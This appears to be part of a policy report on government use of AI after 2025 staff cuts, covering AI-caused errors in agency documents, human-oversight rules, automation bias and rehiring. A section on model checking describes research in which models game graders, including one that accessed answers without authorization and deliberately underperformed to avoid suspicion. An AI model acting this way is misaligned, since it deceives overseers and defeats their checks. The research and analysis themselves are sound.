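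*Human, AI, or Both?* (2026), a study of screening papers for research reviews, comes close to this design, though it did not take place in a government agency. The researchers screened 4,252 records three ways, using two people, a person working with AI, and AI alone. Independent reviewers then checked the decisions. The researchers concluded that AI could reduce reviewers' workload but should not replace them. An agency would need to extend the comparison from choosing papers to drawing conclusions from them.

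The test should count everyone's hours, including those of senior staff who correct drafts. Egan and colleagues counted the hours the two researchers recorded, although senior colleagues also reviewed their work. The test should also include some unusual assignments, because a team can look efficient on routine work after losing the only person who understands a rare problem.

It would also have to be large. If the full team made a serious mistake in 10 percent of its analyses and the smaller team in 20 percent, the agency would need about 200 analyses from each team to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few offices produce that many major analyses in a year, so several would have to pool their results or test shorter assignments.

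The UK government advises planning an evaluation as early as possible when designing an AI project. Many US offices are already late, because the people who would have made up the full team have left. The EPA could compare new AI-assisted toxicity assessments with finished ones from IRIS, its former assessment program, but those are public, so a current model may have learned the answers in training.

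## Errors found in AI-assisted government documents since May 2025

Until an agency runs a fair test of AI-assisted analysis, the best evidence of how it fails in real offices is the mistakes that people happened to find. Since May 2025, journalists, government employees, an Australian academic and a lawyer for American grant recipients have found invented studies, a made-up court quotation, misread laws and contract values almost a thousand times too high. In some of these cases nobody has admitted using AI, and none of them shows that an agency made a mistake because an analyst had left.

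### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On May 22, 2025, a commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published a report on chronic disease in children. Kennedy described its science as "gold-standard", and it cited more than 500 studies and other sources. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of them did not appear to exist. One, on anxiety in adolescents, listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author. Keyes researches mental health, so the reference looked plausible, but CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies* reported that she had not written the study.

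The commission had also misused real studies. Harold Farber, a specialist in children's lung disease, said the commission took research on asthma drugs in one Texas Medicaid program from 2011 to 2015 and applied it to the whole country in 2025 (Fortune's *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist*, 2025). A reviewer would have to read the study and know why one Texas program might not be typical to notice this.

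KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* reports that the White House blamed "formatting issues" for the mistakes, promised to fix them and did not confirm that anyone had used AI. Formatting faults can break links or garble journal names, but they can't create a study that its supposed author never wrote, and they don't explain the stretched Texas data.

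### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In early 2025 DOGE assigned Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. He built a tool that used language models to label inessential contracts "MUNCHABLE", and it flagged more than 2,000. ProPublica found that the tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

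ProPublica also examined the tool's instructions and found that the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which is a few pages. Lavingia told it to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care" but didn't define the terms. The model flagged a contract for internet service, which the department needs.

Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the same $34 million value more than a thousand times, adding up to over $34 billion. Deciding which services a hospital can do without is harder than spotting this error, and requires someone who knows how the hospital runs.

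Lavingia acknowledged that mistakes were made but said VA staff later corrected errors. Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, so at least two-thirds of those the tool had flagged were still in force. That is consistent with some correction, but the department may have kept the contracts for other reasons, and lawmakers complained that its lists of cancelled contracts were incomplete and inaccurate, ProPublica reported. ProPublica also reported that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

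### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA introduced Elsa, a generative AI tool, in June 2025 to help its staff review drugs and other products faster. Employees are supposed to check its answers. According to Gizmodo, CNN interviewed six current and former employees. Three said Elsa helped with tasks such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies. One told CNN that "anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

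The FDA has given conflicting answers about whether its AI system, Elsa, can hallucinate, or invent facts. Its head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem and said Elsa was no different from many other language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. But according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency's position is that Elsa can't hallucinate. Walsh's answer is more believable, because any language model can produce a false sentence. He told RAPS that the FDA keeps Elsa off the internet for security reasons, so Elsa can't check online whether a paper exists, and the reviewer has to do that separately.

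Staff caught these errors while working, and nobody has linked an invented study to an approved drug. Three people's accounts are too few to show how often Elsa invents studies, but they suggest that checking its answers takes up some of the time it saves.

### Choosing and writing regulations

In the summer of 2025, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used DOGE's AI deregulation tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, a summary of a Washington Post report.

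HUD's legal and policy staff were supposed to review the results. But the documents they were given, described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, made elimination "the default case", so it was up to the reviewer to object. If a lawyer needed half an hour to compare each section with the law behind it, 1,083 sections would take about 540 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for nearly seven lawyers.

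A HUD employee who took part said the tool made several errors, attributing mistakes to the people who had drafted the rules when it had misread the law. Suppose a statute requires landlords to keep homes "safe", and a HUD rule requires smoke alarms. The tool might quote that part of the statute accurately, find no mention of alarms, and conclude that HUD had exceeded its authority. That conclusion would be wrong if another section lets HUD define "safe", which a housing lawyer would know.

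DOGE's slides named four of its lawyers as having "vetted and endorsed" the tool, according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, a repost of the Post's article. Their endorsement doesn't mean they checked the tool's reading of each statute. Still, one employee's account doesn't show how often the tool was wrong, or that HUD repealed any rule because of such a mistake.

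The Transportation Department plans to have Google's Gemini draft new rules. ProPublica reported in 2026 that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. The White House had urged agencies to adopt AI faster but not explicitly called for using it to write regulations.

This is a plan rather than a known failure. A draft by Gemini should still go through the department's internal reviews and, usually, public comment, as the automatic braking rule did. Those steps would probably expose an invented study but are less certain to expose a badly chosen baseline.

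### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Analysis bought from consultants can have the same problems. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a 237-page report on welfare enforcement that it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for 440,000 Australian dollars (about US$290,000). Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited papers that didn't exist and quoted words that a federal court had never written. Newsday reported that Rudge alerted the media.

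The department posted a corrected version on October 3. Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and agreed to refund part of its fee, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025). Deloitte also disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model to help produce the report.

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). That may be true, but it would mean the findings never depended on the removed references. Readers would then need to know what the findings did depend on, and only someone able to redo the analysis could tell them. According to the same article, Deloitte had also given a Canadian province a health report containing fabricated research.

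### The 2026 grant notices

On June 23, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress had provided $101 million for the program and reserved most of it for methods that rigorous evaluation had shown to work. The grant notices required applicants to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions when healthy. HHS admitted there that national standards for teaching it were in "near absence", but cited seven articles in support.

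Two counties and two nonprofits sued in July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, swore in a declaration that she could not find five of the seven articles as cited. Two seemed to be "completely made up". The other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), one of the real articles covered sexually transmitted infections among adults with multiple partners, but HHS had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions.

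In August Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy. His opinion, *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), calls such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) attributes the count of bad citations to Cooper, but he was quoting Talmor. Cooper did not find that HHS had used AI. He had other reasons to block the policy, including its vague requirements and a lack of evidence that body literacy prevents pregnancy. The government's lawyers replied that an emergency proceeding did not allow a full discussion of the merits. Both sides were still filing papers in September, according to Georgetown Law's list of case documents.

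HHS issued these notices 13 months after NOTUS exposed the false references in Kennedy's report. If the department had started checking references by then, its checks did not prevent the errors in these notices.

Government lawyers have made similar mistakes in court. In 2026 Judge Brasel complained that a brief for Immigration and Customs Enforcement cited *Planned Parenthood v. Rounds* for points that do not appear in the decision. Raw Story's *Legal experts taken aback as judge catches ICE lawyers citing non-existent cases* reports that immigration advocates suspected AI. But the error alone does not establish that AI was used, because *Rounds* is a real case and lawyers also miscite real cases without AI.

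### Which errors a quick check finds

A careful generalist could have found many of these errors in minutes. Others require someone who knows the subject:

| Error | Where it occurred | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A study that doesn't exist | Kennedy's report, the grant notices, Deloitte's report | Search for the title |
| A similar title in the wrong journal | The grant notices | Look up the journal issue |
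| An invented court quotation | Deloitte's report | Search the judgment |
| A $35,000 contract valued at $34 million | The VA tool | Compare the value with the contract |
| A local study applied to the whole country | Kennedy's report | Read the study and know the field |
| A necessary service marked as inessential | The VA tool | Know how the hospital works |
| A misread statute | The HUD tool | Know housing law |

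A reviewer who checks only a sample of the references can miss the bad ones. Kennedy's report had seven apparently invented sources among roughly 500. Someone who looked up 20 at random would have had about a 25 percent chance of finding one, and would have had to look up about 175 for a 95 percent chance. In the grant notices, five of seven references were bad, so checking any three would have exposed at least one of the bad ones.

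Software can search for every title in a long report, so agencies have little excuse for citing studies that don't exist. But an invented reference is a useful sign that nobody read the draft closely. If an agency automatically removes the fake references and changes nothing else, the misread statutes and overstated findings will remain, and readers will have less reason to suspect them.

### Why these cases give no error rate

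The VA, FDA and HUD tools were AI tools, and Deloitte admitted using AI. For Kennedy's report and the grant notices, AI use is an inference from the pattern of errors. The inference is reasonable because language models often attribute a plausible but nonexistent paper to a real researcher in the right field. A careless person might name the wrong journal, but is less likely to invent a whole study by accident. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told PolitiFact that without disclosure or verification, readers can't know whether such information is based on real evidence.

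People can also misuse research without AI. Techdirt describes a June 2025 report in which Kennedy defended changes to COVID vaccine recommendations by citing unpublished studies and others that did not support his claims. The description gives no indication that AI was involved.

The link to staff cuts is even weaker. HHS replaced few of the people it lost in 2025, but there is no evidence that any of those who left would have checked the faulty references. DOGE gave the VA job to an engineer without relevant experience even though the department still had staff who knew its contracts. Deloitte's report had nothing to do with the American cuts. The FDA and HUD cases are better evidence of the value of expertise, because employees who knew the subject noticed the errors.

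Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because nobody knows how many government documents AI has helped to write. The known cases also come disproportionately from politically contested documents, which attract reporters and lawsuits, and from documents with footnotes, which outsiders can check. This selection could make AI-assisted work look worse than it is. But a bad assumption in an obscure internal memo may never come to light, and the public seldom hears about false references that employees delete from drafts.

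An error rate would also go out of date quickly. The VA tool ran on cheap models that were already outdated in 2025, so its false contract values are a poor guide to how current models would handle the same contracts.

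## Whether a smaller staff can check a model's analysis

Reviewers checking a model's analysis need time, knowledge of the subject, access to the underlying data and the freedom to object. Federal rules require human oversight for some uses of AI but set no minimum for any of these four needs. In experiments, even trained experts often accept wrong advice from AI. A second model can do some of the checking, mainly of claims that have a definite right answer.

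### What a reviewer needs

AI can free up time for checking. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said it could draft in five hours an annual report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). If an expert spent 40 hours checking the draft, the Pentagon would still save more than three-quarters of the time. So even a smaller staff could check such drafts properly, as long as managers set aside some of the time saved. Managers may be tempted to use it for other work, since the number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020.

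Knowledge is harder to protect because analysts learn a subject partly by writing about it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI in software security, cites research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood the work well but learned the least. An office that drafts everything with AI could gradually lose the ability to judge the drafts. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) therefore advises policymakers to remain able to do the work without a model.

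A reviewer also needs the evidence behind a draft. To check a toxicity value, a scientist has to read the animal studies, since a model's summary may leave out an important weakness in them. The analyst's exchange with the model would also help, but it may not be kept, because the National Archives exempts AI use for "personal convenience" from the rules on keeping records, as Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

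Finally, reviewers must be able to reject a draft without risking their jobs. The dismissals of the BLS commissioner and the National Intelligence Council's leaders had nothing to do with AI, but employees who saw them may hesitate to reject a draft their superiors like. Small obstacles also discourage objections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. HUD's reviewers faced a similar obstacle when DOGE made repeal the default.

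### The federal rule on human oversight

The White House budget office (OMB) set the current rule in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its main requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, train the people who operate it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. They must also ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". Agencies had a year to meet these requirements and must stop any use that does not meet them.

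OMB did not define "suitable". An agency could assign one person to review a thousand outputs, or choose reviewers who know the software but not the subject. In the memo's predecessor, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), OMB told agencies to train operators to combat problems "such as automation bias". The 2025 version omits those words but still requires training on how to manage risks from AI, which could cover automation bias.

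The 2025 memo also leaves out much of analysts' work. It exempts intelligence agencies from the high-impact requirements, and it doesn't cover national security systems or most AI used for research. Agencies can run small pilot programs without meeting the requirements, and their chief AI officers can waive a requirement for a particular use after a written risk assessment.

The oversight requirement applies only when a model's output is a "principal basis" for a decision, and for regulatory analysts this may be its biggest gap. Suppose a model drafts the cost-benefit analysis for a safety rule. The agency could conclude that the draft was not a principal basis for the final decision, since the analysis is only one input. The requirement would then not apply, even if nobody had checked the draft's main estimate. OMB separately told agencies to write a policy on generative AI with "adequate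 safeguards", but left them to decide what those are.

Some agencies have since loosened their own requirements or interpreted OMB's narrowly. The government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably don't need the extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB's memo presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for hiring decisions, so this advice depends on treating the tools as only support. At the Department of Homeland Security, the chief AI officer can now waive any part of the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, as FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported in October.

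### Shortages of people to do the overseeing

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called having a human in the loop "untenable". According to Will, Rojas told a conference in October 2026 that the department no longer had the staff or contractors for it, so AI tools would have to "do the work, and then report back to us". He would let an AI agent run without a person in the loop only if it had minimal privileges and the agency had a good risk management framework, an isolated zone in its network and continuous monitoring.

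These safeguards limit the damage a faulty or hijacked agent can do, but they don't test whether its report is right. An agent with access to a single folder of crop surveys can still misread them, and the network monitor would show nothing unusual. Rojas works in IT security, so he may not have had economic or scientific analysis in mind. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with him at the same event and argued for keeping humans in the loop.

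The Pentagon is short of specialists to make its AI trustworthy. Its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 positions as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, an article on a GAO report. That report, *Artificial Intelligence*, says the division was supposed to speed up the use of AI by building trust in it, through rigorous testing and monitoring, and by removing policy barriers.

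As of April 2026, the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 responsible AI plan. A council meant to resolve problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the division that organizes the meetings had been too busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address staffing needs and define how often the council should meet.

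The division doesn't read individual drafts, so its vacancies don't prove that any analysis went unchecked. The vacancies may also have causes other than the 2025 cuts. But reviewers learn from testing where a tool tends to fail, and can check those places first.

### How often experts accept wrong advice

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Many of the best experiments on it involve doctors, whose answers researchers can compare with a known diagnosis.

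In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan asked 44 physicians to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. A randomly chosen half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average accuracy of 84.9 percent with sound advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered accuracy on the other three by about 28 points. The trial measured what happens when a model makes a mistake, which current models do less often than ChatGPT-4o.

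Experience helps people check a model's analysis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
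|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the right answer, though they still got more than half of these cases wrong. An agency that judged its reviewers by their results on ordinary days, when the suggestions are mostly correct, could therefore conclude that senior staff added little.

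*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more as the output gets harder to verify. Policy analysis is often harder to verify than a diagnosis, so the people checking it may defer more.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples before and after seeing AI advice. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to change a right answer to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7 percent, and a wrong answer to a right one 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make those errors larger. The 7 percent understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the advice was correct in many of the 560 assessments.

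The setting of an experiment also affects whether participants show automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their normal work. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. A government toxicologist who reviews a toxicity assessment may therefore do better than the worst results suggest. The same may not be true of an economist covering for a toxicologist who has left, because the economist has a stake in the result but lacks the knowledge.

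Human review can work very well when the reviewer has something to compare the draft with. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. A clinician can compare such a note with their own memory of the visit. Even then, omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. A regulatory analysis could omit a whole category of costs.

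Agencies can also change how reviewers see the model's work. People rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers to questions about documents. One group saw relevant passages from the source, another saw an explanation written by a language model, and a third had only the full document. The passages and explanations both made checking faster, but the explanations led people to trust the answers more and miss more of the wrong ones.

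Showing reviewers the source passages takes almost no effort, but they need time to reach their own conclusion first, and busy people are the most likely to skip that step. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people skip independent checks of automated advice especially often when their mental workload is high.

### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

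In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar, examined 41 such policies and concluded that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which research shows people do badly. Green argues that the policies can also do harm by giving flawed tools unearned legitimacy, because officials can answer any criticism by pointing to the human reviewer. If something goes wrong, the reviewer also takes blame that belongs to the people who chose the tool. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review.

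OMB's memo partly avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that human review is enough. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, and the agency must test the system and get an independent review either way. But the memo does not explicitly require agencies to test the reviewers. An agency could do this cheaply by planting known errors in some drafts and counting how many its staff find.

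Another reply to Green is that imperfect review is better than none, as the speech recognition notes show. This is true once an agency has decided to use a tool. It is less convincing if the agency would have rejected the tool without the promise of human review. The reviewed tool should then be compared with the old way of working, and a reviewer who catches half of the tool's errors may not be enough.

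A named reviewer also gives Congress and the courts someone to question. But questioning reviewers is fair only if they had the time and authority to reject the draft. If they had neither, questioning them will reveal little about why the agency relied on it.

### The arithmetic of review

A simple formula shows how staffing and output affect the number of errors that get through:

Undetected errors = N(1 − cd)

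N is the number of errors in an office's drafts, c is the share of them in drafts that someone reviews, and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches. The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Office | N | c | d | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully staffed | 200 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 126 | 74 |
| After cuts | 200 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 40 | 160 |
| After cuts, with three times the output | 600 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 40 | 560 |

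After the cuts, the office reviews less of its work and has fewer people who know the subject, so undetected errors more than double. If AI then triples the output and the same reviewers read as many drafts as before, they still catch 40 errors, now out of 600. Reading faster may not help, because if they read twice as many drafts but caught half as many errors in each, they would find the same number.

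The assumption in the third row that AI drafts contain as many errors as human ones may be too pessimistic. If the model made about 14 percent fewer errors per draft, the average published document would be no worse than just after the cuts. To keep total undetected errors at 160, the model would have to make about 71 percent fewer errors per draft. Whether the total or the average matters more depends on whether anyone needs the extra documents.

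The formula also counts every error equally, while a good manager would give some errors more weight. An office that can review only 13 percent of its drafts could review the most expensive rules and skip internal memos, but someone still has to know which drafts are likely to contain a costly mistake.

### Errors that comparing drafts will not reveal

Some of a model's errors are random. It might misread a table in one draft and read it correctly in the next. An office can find many such errors by asking for several drafts and comparing them.

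A consistent slant is harder to find, because every draft has it. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on published findings in economics and social science and found that the models systematically failed when the result was counterintuitive. If a job training program lowered people's earnings because they spent months in class instead of working, a model biased toward finding that training helps might interpret ambiguous data as a success every time. Ten drafts would then reach the same conclusion, and a reviewer could mistake that agreement for evidence.

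A model may also write what its reviewer is likely to approve. During training, it can learn to aim for a good score from the automated grader that scores its answers, instead of a good answer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

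The researchers made two copies of each version of the model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. Beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected the late version much more than an earlier one. The late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

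OpenAI did not release these versions, and nobody has shown that a government chatbot writes reports this way. But Højmark and colleagues note that the "grader" could be a monitor that checks a model's work while people use it, and that with a flawed grader, such a model favors answers that look correct over ones that are. They also cite an Anthropic report on a model that gained unauthorized access to the right answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

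A model of this kind could get errors past reviewers whose checks are predictable. If an office's reviewers always confirm that each claim has a real citation and that the tables add up, the model would get those things right but might still choose the assumption that produces the answer its user seems to want. Reviewers would then catch a smaller share of the errors, even though the drafts would look better than before.

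To detect slant or text written to win approval, a reviewer needs a view of the subject that doesn't come from the model. An economist could roughly estimate a rule's benefits before opening the draft, then look into any large difference between the two figures. A small office could do this for a random sample of its analyses if it still employs someone who can make the estimates.

### Using a second model as the checker

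A second model can read every draft, so all work would get some review. This works well when the checks are specific. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) tested a model that verified about 7,000 entries in 200 applications. In 76 percent of cases, its answer was either right or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. Staff would still have to review those cases, because they can't always tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one without checking.

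Models can also be more thorough than people. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI note-taking software, cites a company's finding that clinicians spotted errors in 6.2 percent of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 percent of the same notes. The company had an interest in the result, and some of the extra errors may have been false alarms. But people miss errors in routine documents when they are tired, and a model can check the thousandth note as carefully as the first.

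*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) tested checks on six AI agents. When the only safeguard was a limit on what the agents could access, 19.4 percent of their attempts at a task contained a severe error. Adding fixed rules lowered this to 16.7 percent, and adding a language model as a checker lowered it to 13.2 percent. When the agents' files included misleading information, both checks together lowered the rate from 25 percent to 17.4 percent, a useful improvement that still left many severe errors. The access limits resemble the minimal privileges that Rojas proposed, and this result suggests that such limits need to be combined with checks on content.

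A second model helps least when it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) avoids having a model check itself, because it would have the same biases that caused the errors. A model from another company may have different biases, but it has probably learned from much of the same text. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations of Romanian laws, a model used as a judge could assess how well the texts were structured but missed factual errors.

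Instructions also affect how many errors a checking model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed research papers containing 145 known errors. They detected 12.1 percent of the errors with ordinary instructions and 22.2 percent when told to verify the content. With ordinary instructions, neither model detected any of the claims that reversed a trend in the data. Both models were well behind the best available in 2026, so the rates are out of date, but an agency should still tell a checking model exactly what to verify.

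Shared errors limit how much a second model can help. Suppose that 400 of the 600 errors in the busy office are due to chance and the other 200 come from a slant that both models share. If the second model catches 80 percent of the chance errors and none of the others, 280 errors remain. That is less than half the original total, but 200 of them are errors that only someone with independent knowledge of the subject is likely to notice.

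Reviewers may also hand their work to a model without telling anyone. At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, organizers randomly assigned reviewers to stricter or looser rules on AI. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that 22.5 percent of those under the stricter rules admitted using a language model in ways the rules did not allow, often because of their workload. The choice of rules barely affected how many papers the conference accepted. But if an overworked government analyst did the same, the agency would wrongly believe that a person had checked the draft.

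## Rehiring and rebuilding, 2025 to 2026

Within a day or two of the first mass dismissals in February 2025, agencies began taking back people they had fired. A court or an employment board ordered some of the returns, and in other cases the agency withdrew the notice or invited the person back. Agencies acted fastest where a staff shortage caused immediate trouble, which a shortage of analysts rarely does. Hiring picked up in parts of the government in 2026, but the replacements were often more junior than the people who had left.

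### Nuclear weapons and bird flu

On Thursday, February 13, 2025, the Energy Department fired up to 350 people at the National Nuclear Security Administration, according to three unnamed officials. About 30 percent of the cuts were at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where employees work on reassembling warheads. By late Friday night the agency's acting head, Teresa Robbins, had rescinded all but 28 of the firings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025). The department said it had fired fewer than 50 people, mostly in administrative and clerical jobs, which fits the 28 who stayed fired better than the number first given notice.

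The agency could not reach everyone at first, and some people were unsure about returning. But on February 25 Robbins said that everyone whose firing she had rescinded was back at work (Salem 2025, *Acting NNSA head says unfired employees have been contacted, returned to work*). Robbins had an interest in reporting success, but her statement is still good evidence that a quick reversal can limit the damage. These employees had been away for less than two weeks, so few would have found other jobs.

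The Agriculture Department made a similar mistake that month. It sent termination letters over a weekend to people working on bird flu, then said it was trying to rescind them, according to CBS News' *USDA says it is trying to rehire bird flu experts*. NewsNation's *Bird flu response personnel caught in federal workforce cuts*, citing Politico, reported that the cuts included a quarter of the staff in the office that coordinates 58 animal health laboratories.

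On February 18 a reporter asked President Trump whether such reversals worried him. He replied, "No, not at all," and said officials would sometimes fire people and then put some of them back (Good Morning America). This approach can work if a bad cut causes trouble quickly. The law professor Nicholas Bednar told NPR that things often break almost as soon as employees leave, so agencies have to call them back (Michigan Public). A weak forecast or a badly chosen toxicity value causes no trouble in the first week, so an agency that fires the wrong analysts may get no warning.

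### Reinstatement by order

On March 5, 2025, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints, ordered the Agriculture Department to reinstate nearly 6,000 probationary employees for 45 days (MPR News, *Nearly 6,000 USDA workers fired by Trump ordered back to work*, 2025). Quality Assurance Magazine puts the number at 5,692. The department promised them back pay and a phased return to duty, and said it would pay them while it worked out the details (USDA, 2025).

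Reinstatement did not always put people back to work. Lauren Dueck started a communications job in November 2024 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which includes the National Weather Service. The Commerce Department fired her and more than 700 other probationary employees in late February. After a judge ruled that the firings were probably illegal, the department brought people back on paid leave, and later fired Dueck again (Michigan Public).

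### The disease control agency and the landlord agency

In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services eliminated about 2,400 jobs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It later reinstated about a third of the people it had cut, according to a CNN article, *Trump Administration Scrambles to Rehire Key Federal Workers After DOGE Firings*, reposted on thejackpot.blog. Those reinstated were 450 people, including specialists in HIV and childhood lead exposure, and another 328 who worked on mine safety at the CDC's institute for workplace safety. During the government shutdown that October, the CDC sent layoff notices to 700 people who had worked on responses to diseases such as Ebola, then withdrew the notices, saying they had been sent in error.

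The CDC may find it harder to regain its employees' trust than to fill its vacant jobs. In November 2026 its director, Erica Schwartz, said morale was at an "all-time low", Government Executive reported.

GSA took much longer to reverse its cuts. Its Public Buildings Service, which manages federal offices, shrank from almost 5,700 people in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025. Officials told auditors they had done no workforce planning before the cuts, according to GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026). In September 2025 GSA withdrew the layoff notices of 392 people, about 15 percent of the jobs it had lost. A GSA spokesperson said leaders were "making adjustments" in the interest of taxpayers and that most departures had been voluntary (*The Washington Times*, 2025).

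These are mostly building managers and leasing staff, but the effect GAO documented applies to analysts too. In December 2025 the service's officials had begun to work out which skills were missing, but still did not know how many more people they needed. About a third of the staff who processed sales of federal property had left, and GSA officials were no longer certain that it had properly vetted the properties it was selling, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026).

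### The Brookings count

The most cited total comes from *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025), published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. It counts 25,747 cases in which the administration abruptly fired people and then rehired them. The government keeps no such tally, so the researchers added up cases from news reports and press releases. Courts appear to have ordered about half of the rehirings. In about a quarter, the agency rehired people without a court decision or before one.

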